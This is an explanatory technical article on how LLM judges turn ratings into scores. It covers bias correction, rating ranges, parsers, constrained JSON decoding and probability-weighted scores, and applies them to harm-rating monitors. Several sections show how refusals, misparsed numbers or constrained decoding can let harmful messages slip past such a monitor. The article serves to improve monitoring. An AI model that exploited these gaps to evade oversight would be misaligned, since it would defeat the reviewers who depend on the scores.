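When the judge later rates a text, the program adds $\lambda B(y)$ to the logit of each score. On a 0–4 scale, five equally likely scores would each have a probability of 0.2. If the judge gives "3" a probability of 0.1 when asked for a random number, $B(3)$ is 0.69, and the correction makes a rating of 3 more likely. In a second version, the prompt for random numbers begins with the instructions for the rating task, because the numbers the judge picks most often may depend on the task.

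The test covered five judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters and four tasks. With the task instructions included, the average Spearman correlation rose from 0.344 to 0.380 for summaries, from 0.619 to 0.715 for sentence similarity, and from 0.563 to 0.617 for sentence relatedness (how closely two sentences are connected in meaning). Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama-3.1-8B, whose correlation rose from 0.075 to 0.470. The average for the other four judges rose only from 0.755 to 0.776. An older method, which measures the bias by giving the judge an empty input such as "N/A", did slightly better on relatedness and on the fourth task, rating the helpfulness of chatbot answers.

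The new method barely improved the result for helpfulness, from 0.130 to 0.138. Most of the judges gave most answers a 3 on a 0–4 scale, but they rarely wrote 3 when asked for a random number, so the correction pushed even more ratings towards 3. The number a model gives most often when rating texts can evidently differ from the one it gives most often when picking at random, and the correction then increases the bias.

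In the random-number experiments, Llama and Prometheus (a model trained specifically as a judge) leaned towards the highest number, Gemma towards both ends of the scale, and Qwen and Mistral towards 1. The pattern for Qwen and Mistral differed between a 1–5 scale and scales starting at 0. Adding the task instructions changed the patterns again. Anyone using this kind of correction therefore has to repeat the measurement for each combination of judge, task and range. Both methods also need the model's logits or token probabilities, which commercial interfaces do not always provide.

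### Choosing a range by testing

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) compared rating scales of 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100. Small local judges used them to rate summaries, dialogue, chains of reasoning, the helpfulness of answers and translations. Across 30 combinations of dataset and judge, each scale had the highest Spearman correlation with human ratings at least once.

The better range for a model can depend on the task. When Gemma-2-9B rated the helpfulness of about 100,000 answers, its correlation was 0.409 on the 1–5 scale and 0.385 on the 1–10 scale. On about 150,000 translations, the 1–10 scale did better, with a correlation of 0.180 compared with 0.141 on the 1–5 scale. Sampling error at these dataset sizes is around 0.003, so chance doesn't explain the reversal. In small datasets it easily could, since one range has to come first even if both work equally well.

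Liu and colleagues then tested whether one can pick a good range in advance. For 24 combinations of dataset and judge, they chose the range and score-extraction method that worked best on one set of labelled items and applied them to another set. The average correlation was 0.187, against 0.149 for always using 1–5 and 0.181 for always using 1–10. Choosing with hindsight would have given 0.257, but that figure is too optimistic because the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. When larger datasets counted for more, choosing in advance had a clearer advantage, with an average of 0.167 against 0.027 for 1–5 and 0.100 for 1–10. The benefit of testing ranges seems to depend on having enough labelled items to tell them apart.

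The system that gives the paper its name combines several judges on a shared range. For each possible score $k$, it takes the probability $p_k^{(j)}$ from each judge $j$ and forms a weighted geometric mean:

$$q_k \propto \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \alpha_j \log p_k^{(j)}\Bigr)$$

A small neural network sets the weights $\alpha_j$ separately for each item, and setting $T$ to 0.7 sharpens the result. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by $q_k$. Over ten combinations of dataset and range, the mean correlation was 0.383, compared with 0.304 when all six judges had equal weight. The best single judge in each combination, picked with hindsight, averaged 0.341, which was not significantly different from 0.383. After six more combinations were added, the average gain over the best single judge was 0.039 and statistically significant.

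The choice of range still mattered when judges were combined. For translations rated from 1 to 10, JudgeMoE had a correlation of 0.229 with human ratings, compared with 0.180 for the best single judge. When the same translations were rated from 1 to 5, JudgeMoE's correlation was only 0.038, compared with 0.141 for the best single judge. JudgeMoE multiplies the judges' probabilities, so one judge that gives almost no probability to the right score can outweigh the others. The low result on the 1–5 scale was mainly due to Qwen2.5-7B, whose correlation with human ratings was −0.148 on that scale and 0.037 on the 1–10 scale. Retraining JudgeMoE with only the two judges that did best on separate labelled data raised its correlation on the 1–5 scale to 0.165.

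## Turning written answers into numbers

Most of the comparisons of rating scales relied on a parser to find the number in the judge's written answer, so parsing errors affect the measured ratings. A common, simple parser takes the last number in the text. The table shows what it returns for five possible answers to a request for a harm rating from 1 to 10.

| Problem | Judge's answer | Last number |
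|---|---|---|
| No number | "This message is extremely dangerous." | none |
| Wrong number | "I rate this 2/10." | 10 |
| Outside the range | "Score: 85" | 85 |
| Cut off | "The message makes 3 requests. The first" | 3 |
| Refusal | "I can't assess the 2 recipes in this message." | 2 |

A program can easily detect a missing number or an 85 that lies outside the scale. But the 10, the 3 and the 2 all pass as valid ratings. With a threshold of 7, the message the judge rated 2 goes to a reviewer, while the message it refused to rate goes through as harmless.

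### One answer, five parsers

Suppose the judge writes "on a 1-10 scale I considered 3, but settle on 7/10".

| Parser | Result |
|---|---|
| First number | 1 |
| Last number | 10 |
| Number after the tag "Score:" | none |
| Number before "/10" | 7 |
| Second language model, asked for the final rating | 7, if it reads the sentence correctly |

A judge that always answers this way would never raise an alarm with a first-number parser and would raise one for every message with a last-number parser. The tagged parser finds no score because the judge left out the tag specified in the prompt. A missing score is better than a wrong one because the developer can count the missing scores and query the judge again.

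The choice of parser can matter more than the choice of model. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B once on 1,319 school maths problems (GSM8K) and applied three extraction rules to the same text. Taking the last number gave an accuracy of 90.4%, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, gave 54.6% because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic. Taking the last number worked well here because maths solutions tend to end with the answer. The same rule could do badly on ratings, which often end with the top of the scale, as in "7 out of 10".

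A second language model can cope with more varied wording, but it costs more to run and can misread answers. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, asked smaller models to join the last letters of several names, then used Qwen3-32B to extract the answers from their reasoning. With the same reasoning from Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose from 60.7% when the extractor wrote plain text to 68.9% when software forced it to write exactly four letters in a fixed format.

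### How often parsing fails

The failure rates below come from benchmark questions with known answers and from data extraction, not from ratings. A rating is simpler to write than a mathematical expression, so judges may fail less often, but they can fail for the same reasons.

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 open-weight models to end their responses with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, which they then extracted with regular expressions (text-search patterns). On open-ended maths, Llama-3 70B gave an unreadable answer more than 60% of the time and Qwen-3 32B about 20% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, medium and large models often had failure rates near zero. Larger models generally made fewer formatting errors, though Llama-3 70B was an exception.

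These failures made capable models look weak. Llama-3 70B's measured accuracy on maths was 30.4 percentage points too low, and unreadable answers accounted for 29.0 of those points. Gemma-3 27B gave almost no unreadable answers to questions about a passage of text, but its measured accuracy was still 28.7 points too low, often because a correct answer was wordier than the reference answer. Numeric ratings mostly avoid this mismatch in wording.

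Length limits are another cause. In Verma's tests with a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B hit the limit on 59.2% of the maths problems and scored 51.6%. With a limit of 1,024, it hit the limit on 0.2% and scored 93.2%. When Verma switched on the model's built-in reasoning and kept the limit at 256, every answer stopped before the reasoning ended. Accuracy was still 8.4%, presumably because the parser found some correct numbers in the unfinished reasoning. If a judge's answer stops early, the parser could likewise mistake a number mentioned in passing for the rating.

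*Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2025) tested seven small models on extracting information from clinical notes in three structured formats. In JSON, a format that stores values in named fields, Llama-3.1-8B's output was readable for 59.8% of notes when the prompt asked for anything medically relevant, and 97.8% when it asked for one kind of information. Phi-4 reached 100% in both cases. Common failures included endless repetition and blood pressure readings such as 128/68 without the quotation marks that JSON requires. A model judging patient records could make the same mistake in its explanation, which would make the whole answer unreadable even if the score was valid.

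Number formats differ between languages. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined a widely used parser for a multilingual maths test. The parser deletes commas, treats a dot as a decimal point and removes zeros at the end of a decimal, so it reads "2.000", which means two thousand in many languages, as 2. The same steps would turn a French rating of "7,5" into 75 and a probability of "0,8" into 8. A range check on a 0–100 scale would miss both errors.

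With this parser, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Adapting the parser to French number formats raised the French score by about 10 points, and correcting mistranslated questions added another 8.4, leaving a gap of 1.2 points between the two languages. Gemma 3 27B rose from 45.2% to 91.2% in Bengali after both corrections, mainly because it had written its answers in Bengali numerals.

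The replacement parser takes the last number and drops two zeros after a comma or dot. This works because every answer in the test is a whole number. For ratings with decimals, a developer could instead require JSON numbers, which always use a dot as the decimal point.

### A parser with several layers

Many parsers try a strict rule first and fall back on looser ones. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, built such a parser for arithmetic answers and checked it by hand on 500 responses. It first looks for an answer in a LaTeX box, which the prompt requests. If that fails, it looks for phrases such as "the answer is", then code blocks, and finally numbers in the last lines.

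| Layer | Share of responses handled | Successful extraction | Wrong answer extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 68.4% | 94.2% | 0.3% |
| Answer phrase | 22.3% | 88.7% | 1.8% |
| Code block | 5.1% | 85.3% | 2.4% |
| Last lines | 4.2% | 72.1% | 8.7% |
| Whole parser | 100% | 98.7% | 0.9% |

The last layer extracted a wrong answer 29 times as often as the first. For a risk score, it may be better to leave out that layer and record the score as missing.

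The table gives an overall success rate of 98.7%, but weighting each layer's success rate by its share of responses gives only 91.6%. The higher figure would make sense if later layers recovered most of the answers that earlier ones missed, but then the shares would mean something different.

The parser also rejects candidates that fail a task-specific check, and some of these checks use the right answer. For a sorting problem, for example, it accepts only a correctly sorted list of the original numbers. A rating has no right answer to check against, so a rating parser can test only whether the number is allowed and whether it comes from the judge's conclusion.

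### What to do when there is no score

Benchmarks treat unreadable answers differently. Srivastava and colleagues exclude them from accuracy because they see them as failures of the model, not the parser. That seems a better argument for counting them as wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives an unreadable answer zero on all its content measures. According to *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026), standard multiple-choice protocols replace it with a random option. With four options, a quarter of these replacements are correct on average, so a model that gives unreadable answers to 20% of questions gains five percentage points.

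For risk scores, the choice matters most when refusals are more common on harmful items. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites some evidence that severity has this kind of effect, from a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain a probability for more severe scenarios.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 messages, of which 200 are harmful. If the judge rated them all, it would give a 7 or more to 160 harmful messages and 40 harmless ones. But it refuses to rate 60 of the harmful messages and 20 of the harmless ones. Assume that, within each group, the refused messages would have had the same mix of ratings as the others, and that a second attempt gets a rating for all 20 refused harmless messages but only 20 of the 60 harmful ones.

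| Policy | Alarm rate | Harmful messages caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 20.0% | 80% | 5.0% |
| Drop unrated messages | 16.4% | 56% | 4.9% |
| Retry once, then drop | 17.5% | 64% | 5.0% |
| Assign a rating of 1 | 15.1% | 56% | 4.9% |
| Assign a random rating from 1 to 10 | 18.3% | 68% | 5.9% |
| Assign a rating of 10 | 23.1% | 86% | 7.4% |

The alarm rate is a share of all messages, except in the two rows that drop messages, where it is a share of only the rated messages. The other two columns are always shares of all harmful or all harmless messages.

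Dropping unrated messages is particularly misleading in an evaluation because it hides the effect of refusals. The judge caught 112 of the 140 harmful messages it rated, or 80%, but in use the service catches only 56% of harmful messages. Retrying only partly helps because the messages that still have no rating are mostly harmful. At temperature zero, a retry may produce the same refusal.

Scoring refusals as 10 catches more harmful messages than using a judge that never refuses, because a refused message is more likely to be harmful. In this example, 75% of the refused messages are harmful, compared with 20% of all messages. It therefore makes sense for a service to send refusals to a reviewer, under a separate label so that nobody mistakes them for ratings of 10. An evaluation can report the alarm rate twice, counting missing scores first as harmless and then as alarms. Here the two rates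 are 15.1% and 23.1%, a range that includes the true 20%.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A developer can avoid many parsing errors by having the judge answer in JSON, for example {"reason": "The message asks how to...", "score": 7}. A schema specifies the fields and the values that each may hold, such as whole numbers from 1 to 10. If the prompt merely asks for this format, the model can still write something else. Constrained decoding enforces the format as the model writes:

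1. A program turns the schema into rules for which tokens may come next.
2. The model computes its usual next-token distribution.
3. The program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, $Z$, so that they again add up to one.
5. It draws a token, updates the list of permitted tokens and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

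For a permitted token $t$, the new probability is

$$p_C(t) = \frac{p(t)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{t' \text{ permitted}} p(t')$$

Suppose that after the text `"score":`, the model assigns a probability of 0.48 to "7", 0.32 to "8" and 0.20 to tokens that cannot begin a whole number. The probabilities of "7" and "8" sum to $Z = 0.80$. Dividing each by $Z$ gives 0.60 and 0.40, which keeps their ratio the same.

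The method considers only the next token, which can produce strange results. For example, a judge might ignore the 1–10 scale and start to write 15, meaning 15 out of 100. If the model writes numbers digit by digit, the rules allow the "1" but not the "5" after it, so the judge must either stop at 1 or add a zero to make 10. Researchers have proposed methods that take complete answers into account, but these can only approximate the right distribution because calculating it exactly takes too much compute.

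Constrained decoding also hides refusals. A judge that would have begun with "I can't" must instead write a JSON object containing a number, so the developer gets a score and no warning that the judge would have refused. A schema can avoid this by allowing an empty score or including a separate field for refusals.

### Whether the format costs accuracy

Two sets of experiments measured the effect of asking for JSON separately from the effect of enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on competition maths (MATH-500), science questions and logic puzzles, using four formats. Verma tested three models on 200 problems from GSM8K. The table shows only the results for JSON on maths, as percentage-point changes in accuracy relative to free-text answers. Models with built-in reasoning had it turned off.

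| Model | Test | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | MATH-500 | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| OLMo3.1-32B | MATH-500 | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| OLMo3-7B | MATH-500 | −6.3 | −9.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | MATH-500 | −11.9 | −22.8 |
| Nemotron3-nano | MATH-500 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | MATH-500 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | MATH-500 | −0.5 | +2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MATH-500 | +1.1 | +3.0 |
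| Grok 4.1 Fast | MATH-500 | +2.1 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | +4.2 | +3.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | GSM8K | +5.7 | +1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | −3.4 | −28.7 |

Lee and colleagues concluded that the request causes most of the loss. Across all tasks and formats, the six open-weight models lost an average of 3.9 points from the request and another 1.6 from enforcement. Verma concluded that enforcement causes most of the loss, mainly because Llama-3.1-8B lost 25.3 points when enforcement was added to the request. Neither conclusion holds for every model. Even in Lee and colleagues' results, enforcing JSON on maths nearly doubled the loss for Qwen3-32B and SmolLM3-3B.

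Nguyen and colleagues argue that enforcement cannot make answers worse if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay the same. As long as the rules permit the correct answer, removing other tokens can only raise its probability, as happened to "7" in the example above. In their tests on open-weight models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding under the same prompt and format. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from ruling out impossible answers, such as those with the wrong number of letters.

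Their proof covers only the final answer. If the rules also apply to the reasoning text, the model may reason differently, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that the result could be better or worse. They also count a correct answer as wrong if the program cannot extract it, so some of the gain comes from easier parsing, which is still an advantage for a risk score.

Task difficulty seems to explain part of the disagreement. When asked for JSON, Qwen3-8B became less accurate on competition maths but more accurate on school maths. Fan (2026) found a similar pattern in *Capacity, Not Format*. Requesting JSON changed the accuracy of four models by at most four points on GSM8K. On the hardest problems in a competition maths test, it lowered accuracy from 62.3% to 34.3% for GPT-4o-mini and from 88.7% to 52.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%.

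Haiku lost 36 points in Fan's test but gained slightly in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Fan's schema was unusually demanding, with fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step, and Haiku often ran out of tokens before it finished. GPT-4o-mini's loss had a different cause, since it remained at 28 points with four times the token limit. When Fan asked for the same content in ordinary prose, Haiku scored 80.7%, so most of its loss came from the format rather than the longer instructions.

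Rating a message and giving a short reason is much easier than competition maths, and the newer commercial models lost little or nothing with simpler schemas. Enforced JSON is a sensible default for such models. Small open-weight models need testing on labelled items first, because one may react as badly as Llama-3.1-8B did. Speed is a smaller concern, because Verma found that constrained decoding slowed generation by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.27.

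An answer can fit the required format and still contain the wrong value. In the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, 99.3% of GPT-5.4's answers fitted the schema, but only 79.8% of the values exactly matched the reference. The benchmark comes from a company that ranks its own model in it, though the gap appears across the models tested. Verma found the same problem when models had to choose a software function and fill in its inputs. Enforcing the schema raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%.

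### Put the reason before the score

A model writes the fields of a JSON object in order, and each token depends only on what comes before it. If the score comes first, the reason can justify the score but cannot change it. The schema used by Nguyen and colleagues therefore puts the reason before the answer.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested how explanations affect the numbers that models give to probability words. They describe the explanation as coming before the final answer, but their prompt asks for a "number" field and then a "reason" field. Most models gave more consistent numbers with this prompt. If the models wrote the number first, the written explanation cannot have caused the improvement, although the different prompt or hidden reasoning might have.

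Some interfaces prevent a model from reasoning before it answers. When Fan tested GPT-4o-mini in a mode that forces it to reply with a function call, the model wrote only the function's inputs, and its accuracy on hard maths fell from 60% to 10%. A developer who collects scores this way may therefore get direct scoring even if the prompt asks for reasoning first.

The model can also reason in ordinary text before writing the JSON. In Fan's tests, this raised Haiku's accuracy from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% for free text alone. GPT-4o-mini rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, close to its 59.6% for free text. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model answer freely and then convert the answer in a second step. For ratings, the benefit depends on whether reasoning improves the score. Models with built-in reasoning do that reasoning before they start the JSON,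 so the order of the fields should matter less for them.

### Answers in words

A judge may also answer with a phrase such as "unlikely" or "high risk", which the developer then has to turn into a number. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to convert 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into probabilities from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with a summary of 20 studies of people.

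On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people did and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most other words, they gave higher numbers than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. People also disagree with each other about this word. Some put it near zero and others near 50%. With an alarm threshold of 50%, "possible" would raise an alarm if it were converted using the models' average, but not if it were converted using the people's.

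Models and people also differed in the probabilities they gave to opposite terms. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact complements, their probabilities would add up to 100%. The sum was about 96% for models and 85% for people. A developer who uses numbers from a study of people may therefore misinterpret a model's answers, and individual models also differ from one another.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested the opposite direction by giving nine models sets of simulated predictions and asking them to choose one of seven labels, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same label when they saw the same input again, but they sometimes gave a stronger label to a lower probability. The setting also affected their choices, for instance whether the prediction concerned cancer or a restaurant. Stating the most likely probability in the prompt reduced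 this effect but did not solve the problem. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues call this miscalibration, although their measure mainly tests whether the labels are in the right order.

These studies used probability words, but "high risk" can refer to severity as well as probability. A prompt should therefore define each label, for example "high risk means at least a 20% chance of serious injury", and allow only those labels.

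If the judge writes a free description instead, a program can match it to the closest label. Nowak and colleagues did this for multiple-choice questions. They had models write out the full answer, converted the answer and each option into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and picked the option whose embedding was most similar to the answer's. They also replaced the letters A to D with identical dashes. Across 13 models, accuracy then had about a third of its previous variance when the correct option changed position.

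The same method could match a judge's description to the written levels of a severity scale. However, neighbouring levels are harder to tell apart than most multiple-choice options, and "serious harm is likely" differs from "serious harm is unlikely" by only two letters. Developers should first test such a parser on descriptions that people have already matched to the scale, including many with negations.

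## Reading the score from token probabilities

A written rating is only one of several numbers the judge might have given. In the first section's example, the judge wrote "7" but had also given probabilities of 0.25 to "8", 0.15 to "6" and 0.05 to "5". A developer with access to these probabilities can compute a token-read score in four steps:

1. Fix the position in the answer where the rating appears.
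2. Collect the probability $p_k$ of each allowed rating $k$ at that position.
3. Divide each by their sum, so that they add up to one.
4. Take the most likely rating, or average the ratings using the probabilities as weights.

In symbols, step 3 gives

$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

and step 4 gives one of two scores:

$$\text{most likely rating} = \arg\max_k q_k, \qquad \text{expected score} = \sum_k k\,q_k$$

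The expected score in the example is 7.00. Unlike a sampled rating, it is the same every time the program calculates it from that distribution.

### Finding the rating token

The easiest way to fix the rating's position is to write the start of the judge's answer, such as "Score:", so that the next token has to be the rating. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, did this with three open-weight judges. When the interface doesn't allow it, the program has to search the answer for the right token, and may wrongly pick another number, such as the 2 in "Step 2". *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that handle images and text, looks first for "Score:", then for a rating near the words "score" or "rating", and finally for the last valid digit. A manual check of 300 answers found no errors.

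Wang, Zhang and Choi's program records a 1, the lowest score, if it finds no rating. This is cautious for ratings of quality but not for ratings of harm.

The same rating can also correspond to several tokens, such as "7" with and without a space before it, and the program should add their probabilities together. A rule that matches too loosely will include unrelated words. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three open-weight models judge their own maths solutions with a YES or a NO. For one of them, Gemma 3, a simple rule for finding variants of "NO" matched 765 tokens in the vocabulary, including "not" and "November". Those words had very low probabilities at that position, so switching to exact matching changed AUROC by at most 0.0011.

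Dividing by the sum hides how much probability the ratings had, so it can conceal a refusal, as constrained decoding does. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that uses ratings from 0 to 100, therefore checks the total before dividing. Its judge can answer "REF" when a response is a refusal. If the ratings and "REF" together have a probability below 0.25, the benchmark leaves the response out of the main analysis and reports it separately. If "REF" is more likely than all the ratings combined, the response counts as a refusal.

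### Why take the average

Suppose the correct rating of an item is uncertain, and the judge's probabilities describe that uncertainty accurately. Let $\mu$ be the expected score. If the program reports a number $a$, its expected squared error is

$$\sum_k q_k (k-a)^2 = \sum_k q_k (k-\mu)^2 + (\mu - a)^2$$

The cross term drops out because the deviations from $\mu$ average to zero. The first term on the right is the variance, which doesn't depend on $a$, and the second is zero only when $a = \mu$. So the mean gives the smallest expected squared error. The most likely rating, by contrast, has the best chance of being exactly right, and the median minimises the expected absolute error.

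Here are two items on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 | 3 | 3.20 |
| Item B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.20 |

At temperature zero the judge outputs "3" for both items, although 4 is nearly as likely as 3 for item A and has zero probability for item B. Reporting the mean would give an expected squared error equal to the variance, which is 0.66 for both items. Reporting 3 instead raises the error to 0.70 for item A and 1.30 for item B.

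A threshold chosen for written ratings may not suit expected scores. On a 1–10 scale, a judge that gives a probability of 0.5 to "7", 0.3 to "6" and 0.2 to "5" will most often write 7. The expected score is only 6.3, so the message no longer reaches a threshold of 7. Expected scores also rarely reach the ends of the scale, since a message can only score 10 if every other rating has zero probability. If the alarm should mean "4 or worse", the developer can instead add up the probabilities of those ratings, which gives 40% for item A and zero for item B.

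### TrustJudge and lost information

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *TrustJudge* that judges contradict themselves partly because a single written rating discards information. They prove that two different distributions can have the same discrete score but different expected scores, as items A and B do. The expected score also discards information. It is 3 for a judge that puts all its probability on 3, and also for one that splits its probability equally between 1 and 5. The second case is probably more urgent for a safety reviewer.

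TrustJudge has the judge model rate answers on a finer scale, for example 1–100 instead of 1–5, and averages the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. The paper tests this on about 10,800 pairs of chatbot answers, counting how often a judge's separate ratings of the two answers conflict with its choice when it compares them directly. With written ratings from 1 to 5, Llama-3.1-70B contradicted itself on 23.3% of pairs and GPT-4o on 28.0%. With TrustJudge, the figures fell to 14.9% and 22.6%.

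Most of this improvement comes from averaging in general. G-Eval, an older method, already reached 15.8% and 23.2% in a version that averages without first dividing the probabilities by their sum. Part of the improvement is also automatic, because two equal ratings count as a conflict whenever the judge prefers one answer in the direct comparison. Even breaking ties at random would remove about half of those conflicts.

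TrustJudge's scores contradicted each other less often but were not much more accurate. In 45% to 57% of cases on the 5-point scale, depending on the judge, TrustJudge's score was closer than the written rating to a reference score that people had checked. On the 100-point scale, the range was 52% to 56%. The 5-point reference scores may favour written ratings, which can match a whole number exactly.

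The method's published formula can mislead anyone who copies it, because it weights each rating by $e^{p_k}$ instead of $p_k$. Taken literally, it gives items A and B scores of 3.05 and 2.85 instead of 3.20 and 2.20. If a judge is certain of a 5, the score is only 3.51, and if it is certain of 100 on a 100-point scale, the score is 51.3. The accompanying text describes converting the probabilities to logits first. If those logits are log-probabilities, the exponential turns them back into probabilities and the result is the ordinary expected score.

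The formula's last step, which converts the result back to the original scale, also omits the minimum values of the two scales. As a result, 100 becomes 4.04 instead of 5, and 1 becomes 0.04 instead of 1. Neither problem changes the order of items much, but either would make a fixed threshold unreliable.

### Do token probabilities express uncertainty?

Averaging is best justified if the token probabilities reflect the judge's uncertainty about the item. Strictly, they only measure how likely the judge is to write each rating, which also depends on its bias toward certain numbers.

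In Gulati and Wunder's results, between 68% and 96% of the YES probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1 across six combinations of model and test. If these probabilities expressed uncertainty accurately, at most about 2% of the near-certain verdicts would be wrong.

For Llama 3.1 8B on competition maths, the true share of near-certain verdicts that were wrong was at least ten times higher. The model judged 4,466 of its own solutions, of which 49% were wrong. Its YES and NO verdicts had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct solutions it accepted and the share of incorrect ones it rejected) of only 52.2%, so at least 2,100 verdicts were wrong. Only 1,427 verdicts were not near-certain. Even if all of those were wrong, about 680 of the 3,039 near-certain verdicts, or 22%, must have been wrong too.

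The probabilities were still useful for ranking. AUROC for this model was 0.522 with the plain verdicts and 0.696 with the YES probabilities. It also rose in the other five combinations, from a range of 0.545–0.703 to 0.697–0.873. A YES probability of 0.999 therefore tends to be stronger evidence for YES than one of 0.985, even though neither can be taken literally. The proof that the mean minimises squared error does not apply to probabilities this inaccurate, so the choice between the mean and the most likely rating has to be based on experiments.

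### The mean against the most likely rating

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two with GPT-4o and three smaller judges. The judges rated chatbot answers from 1 to 9, and the researchers checked whether the answer people preferred got the higher score. A tie counted as half a point. They used 2,985 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human raters all agreed.

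The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, some of which used prompts that showed the judge both answers together. Rating one answer at a time with direct scoring is closest to rating messages for risk, and there the mean was more accurate in 19 of 20 cases. The table gives the accuracy of these direct ratings in percent.

| Judge | RewardBench, most likely | RewardBench, mean | Safety pairs, most likely | Safety pairs, mean | MT-Bench, most likely | MT-Bench, mean |
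|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 71.9 | 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 75.7 | 79.6 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 73.4 | 76.6 | 73.5 | 81.6 |

The mean also helped on RewardBench's safety pairs, which test whether a response handles a sensitive request well, but only by 1.2 to 3.9 percentage points. The gains were largest on maths and code, at about 8 to 19 points.

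The mean also had lower squared errors than the most likely rating. On RewardBench, its error was 0.102 for GPT-4o and 0.155 for Llama, compared with 0.118 and 0.192 for the most likely rating. On MT-Bench, the figures were 0.097 and 0.104, compared with 0.145 and 0.142. These errors measure how well the difference between two scores predicts which answer people prefer, not how close a single score is to a human rating.

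Nearly all of the gain in accuracy comes from breaking ties. On RewardBench, the most likely ratings tied on 17% of GPT-4o's pairs, and the mean picked the preferred answer in 72% of those. A tie counts as half a correct answer, so breaking the ties should add about 3.7 percentage points, and the actual gain was 4.0. For Llama, it should add about 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1. In a message queue, the mean would help to order the messages that the judge rated 7, but would do much less to correct a badly wrong rating.

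To see whether a finer scale would be an easier way to avoid ties, the researchers repeated the test with ratings from 1 to 99, using several methods that produce whole numbers. The table shows the share of RewardBench pairs that tied.

| Method | GPT-4o, 9 points | GPT-4o, 99 points | Llama, 9 points | Llama, 99 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely rating | 17% | 20% | 35% | 24% |
| Mean, rounded | 16% | 3% | 26% | 7% |
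| Median | 17% | 9% | 29% | 11% |
| 1st percentile | 16% | 8% | 23% | 8% |

GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied more often on a 99-point scale than on a 9-point scale, probably because they cluster on round numbers. Their accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.0% to 81.7%, while the rounded mean's accuracy rose from 85.2% to 86.5%. The unrounded mean's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 86.7% for GPT-4o and stayed at 79.3% for Llama. A 9-point scale is therefore enough for developers who can use the unrounded mean, but those who need whole numbers could round the mean on a 99-point scale.

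### Leaning towards the worse rating

Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried methods that penalise an answer if the judge gives some probability to a low score. One subtracts the typical size of the downward deviations from the mean:

$$\mu - \sqrt{\sum_{k<\mu} q_k(\mu-k)^2}$$

This raised accuracy on RewardBench slightly, from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama. On MT-Bench, accuracy rose by 0.2 points for GPT-4o and fell by 0.1 points for Llama. The 1st-percentile method goes further and takes the lowest score at which the judge's cumulative probability reaches at least 1%. It was more accurate than the most likely rating in all four comparisons but less accurate than the mean.

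For harm ratings, caution means scoring higher, so the developer would add the typical upward deviation instead. Item A would then score 3.71 and item B 2.74. The gap between the cautious score and the expected score is larger for rare, severe outcomes. If a judge assigns a message a probability of 0.97 for "1" and 0.03 for "10", the expected score is 1.27, but the 99th percentile is 10. Such a rule depends heavily on small token probabilities, and the experiment tested it on preferences between chatbot answers, so it needs a separate test on harmful messages.

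### When 85 is two tokens

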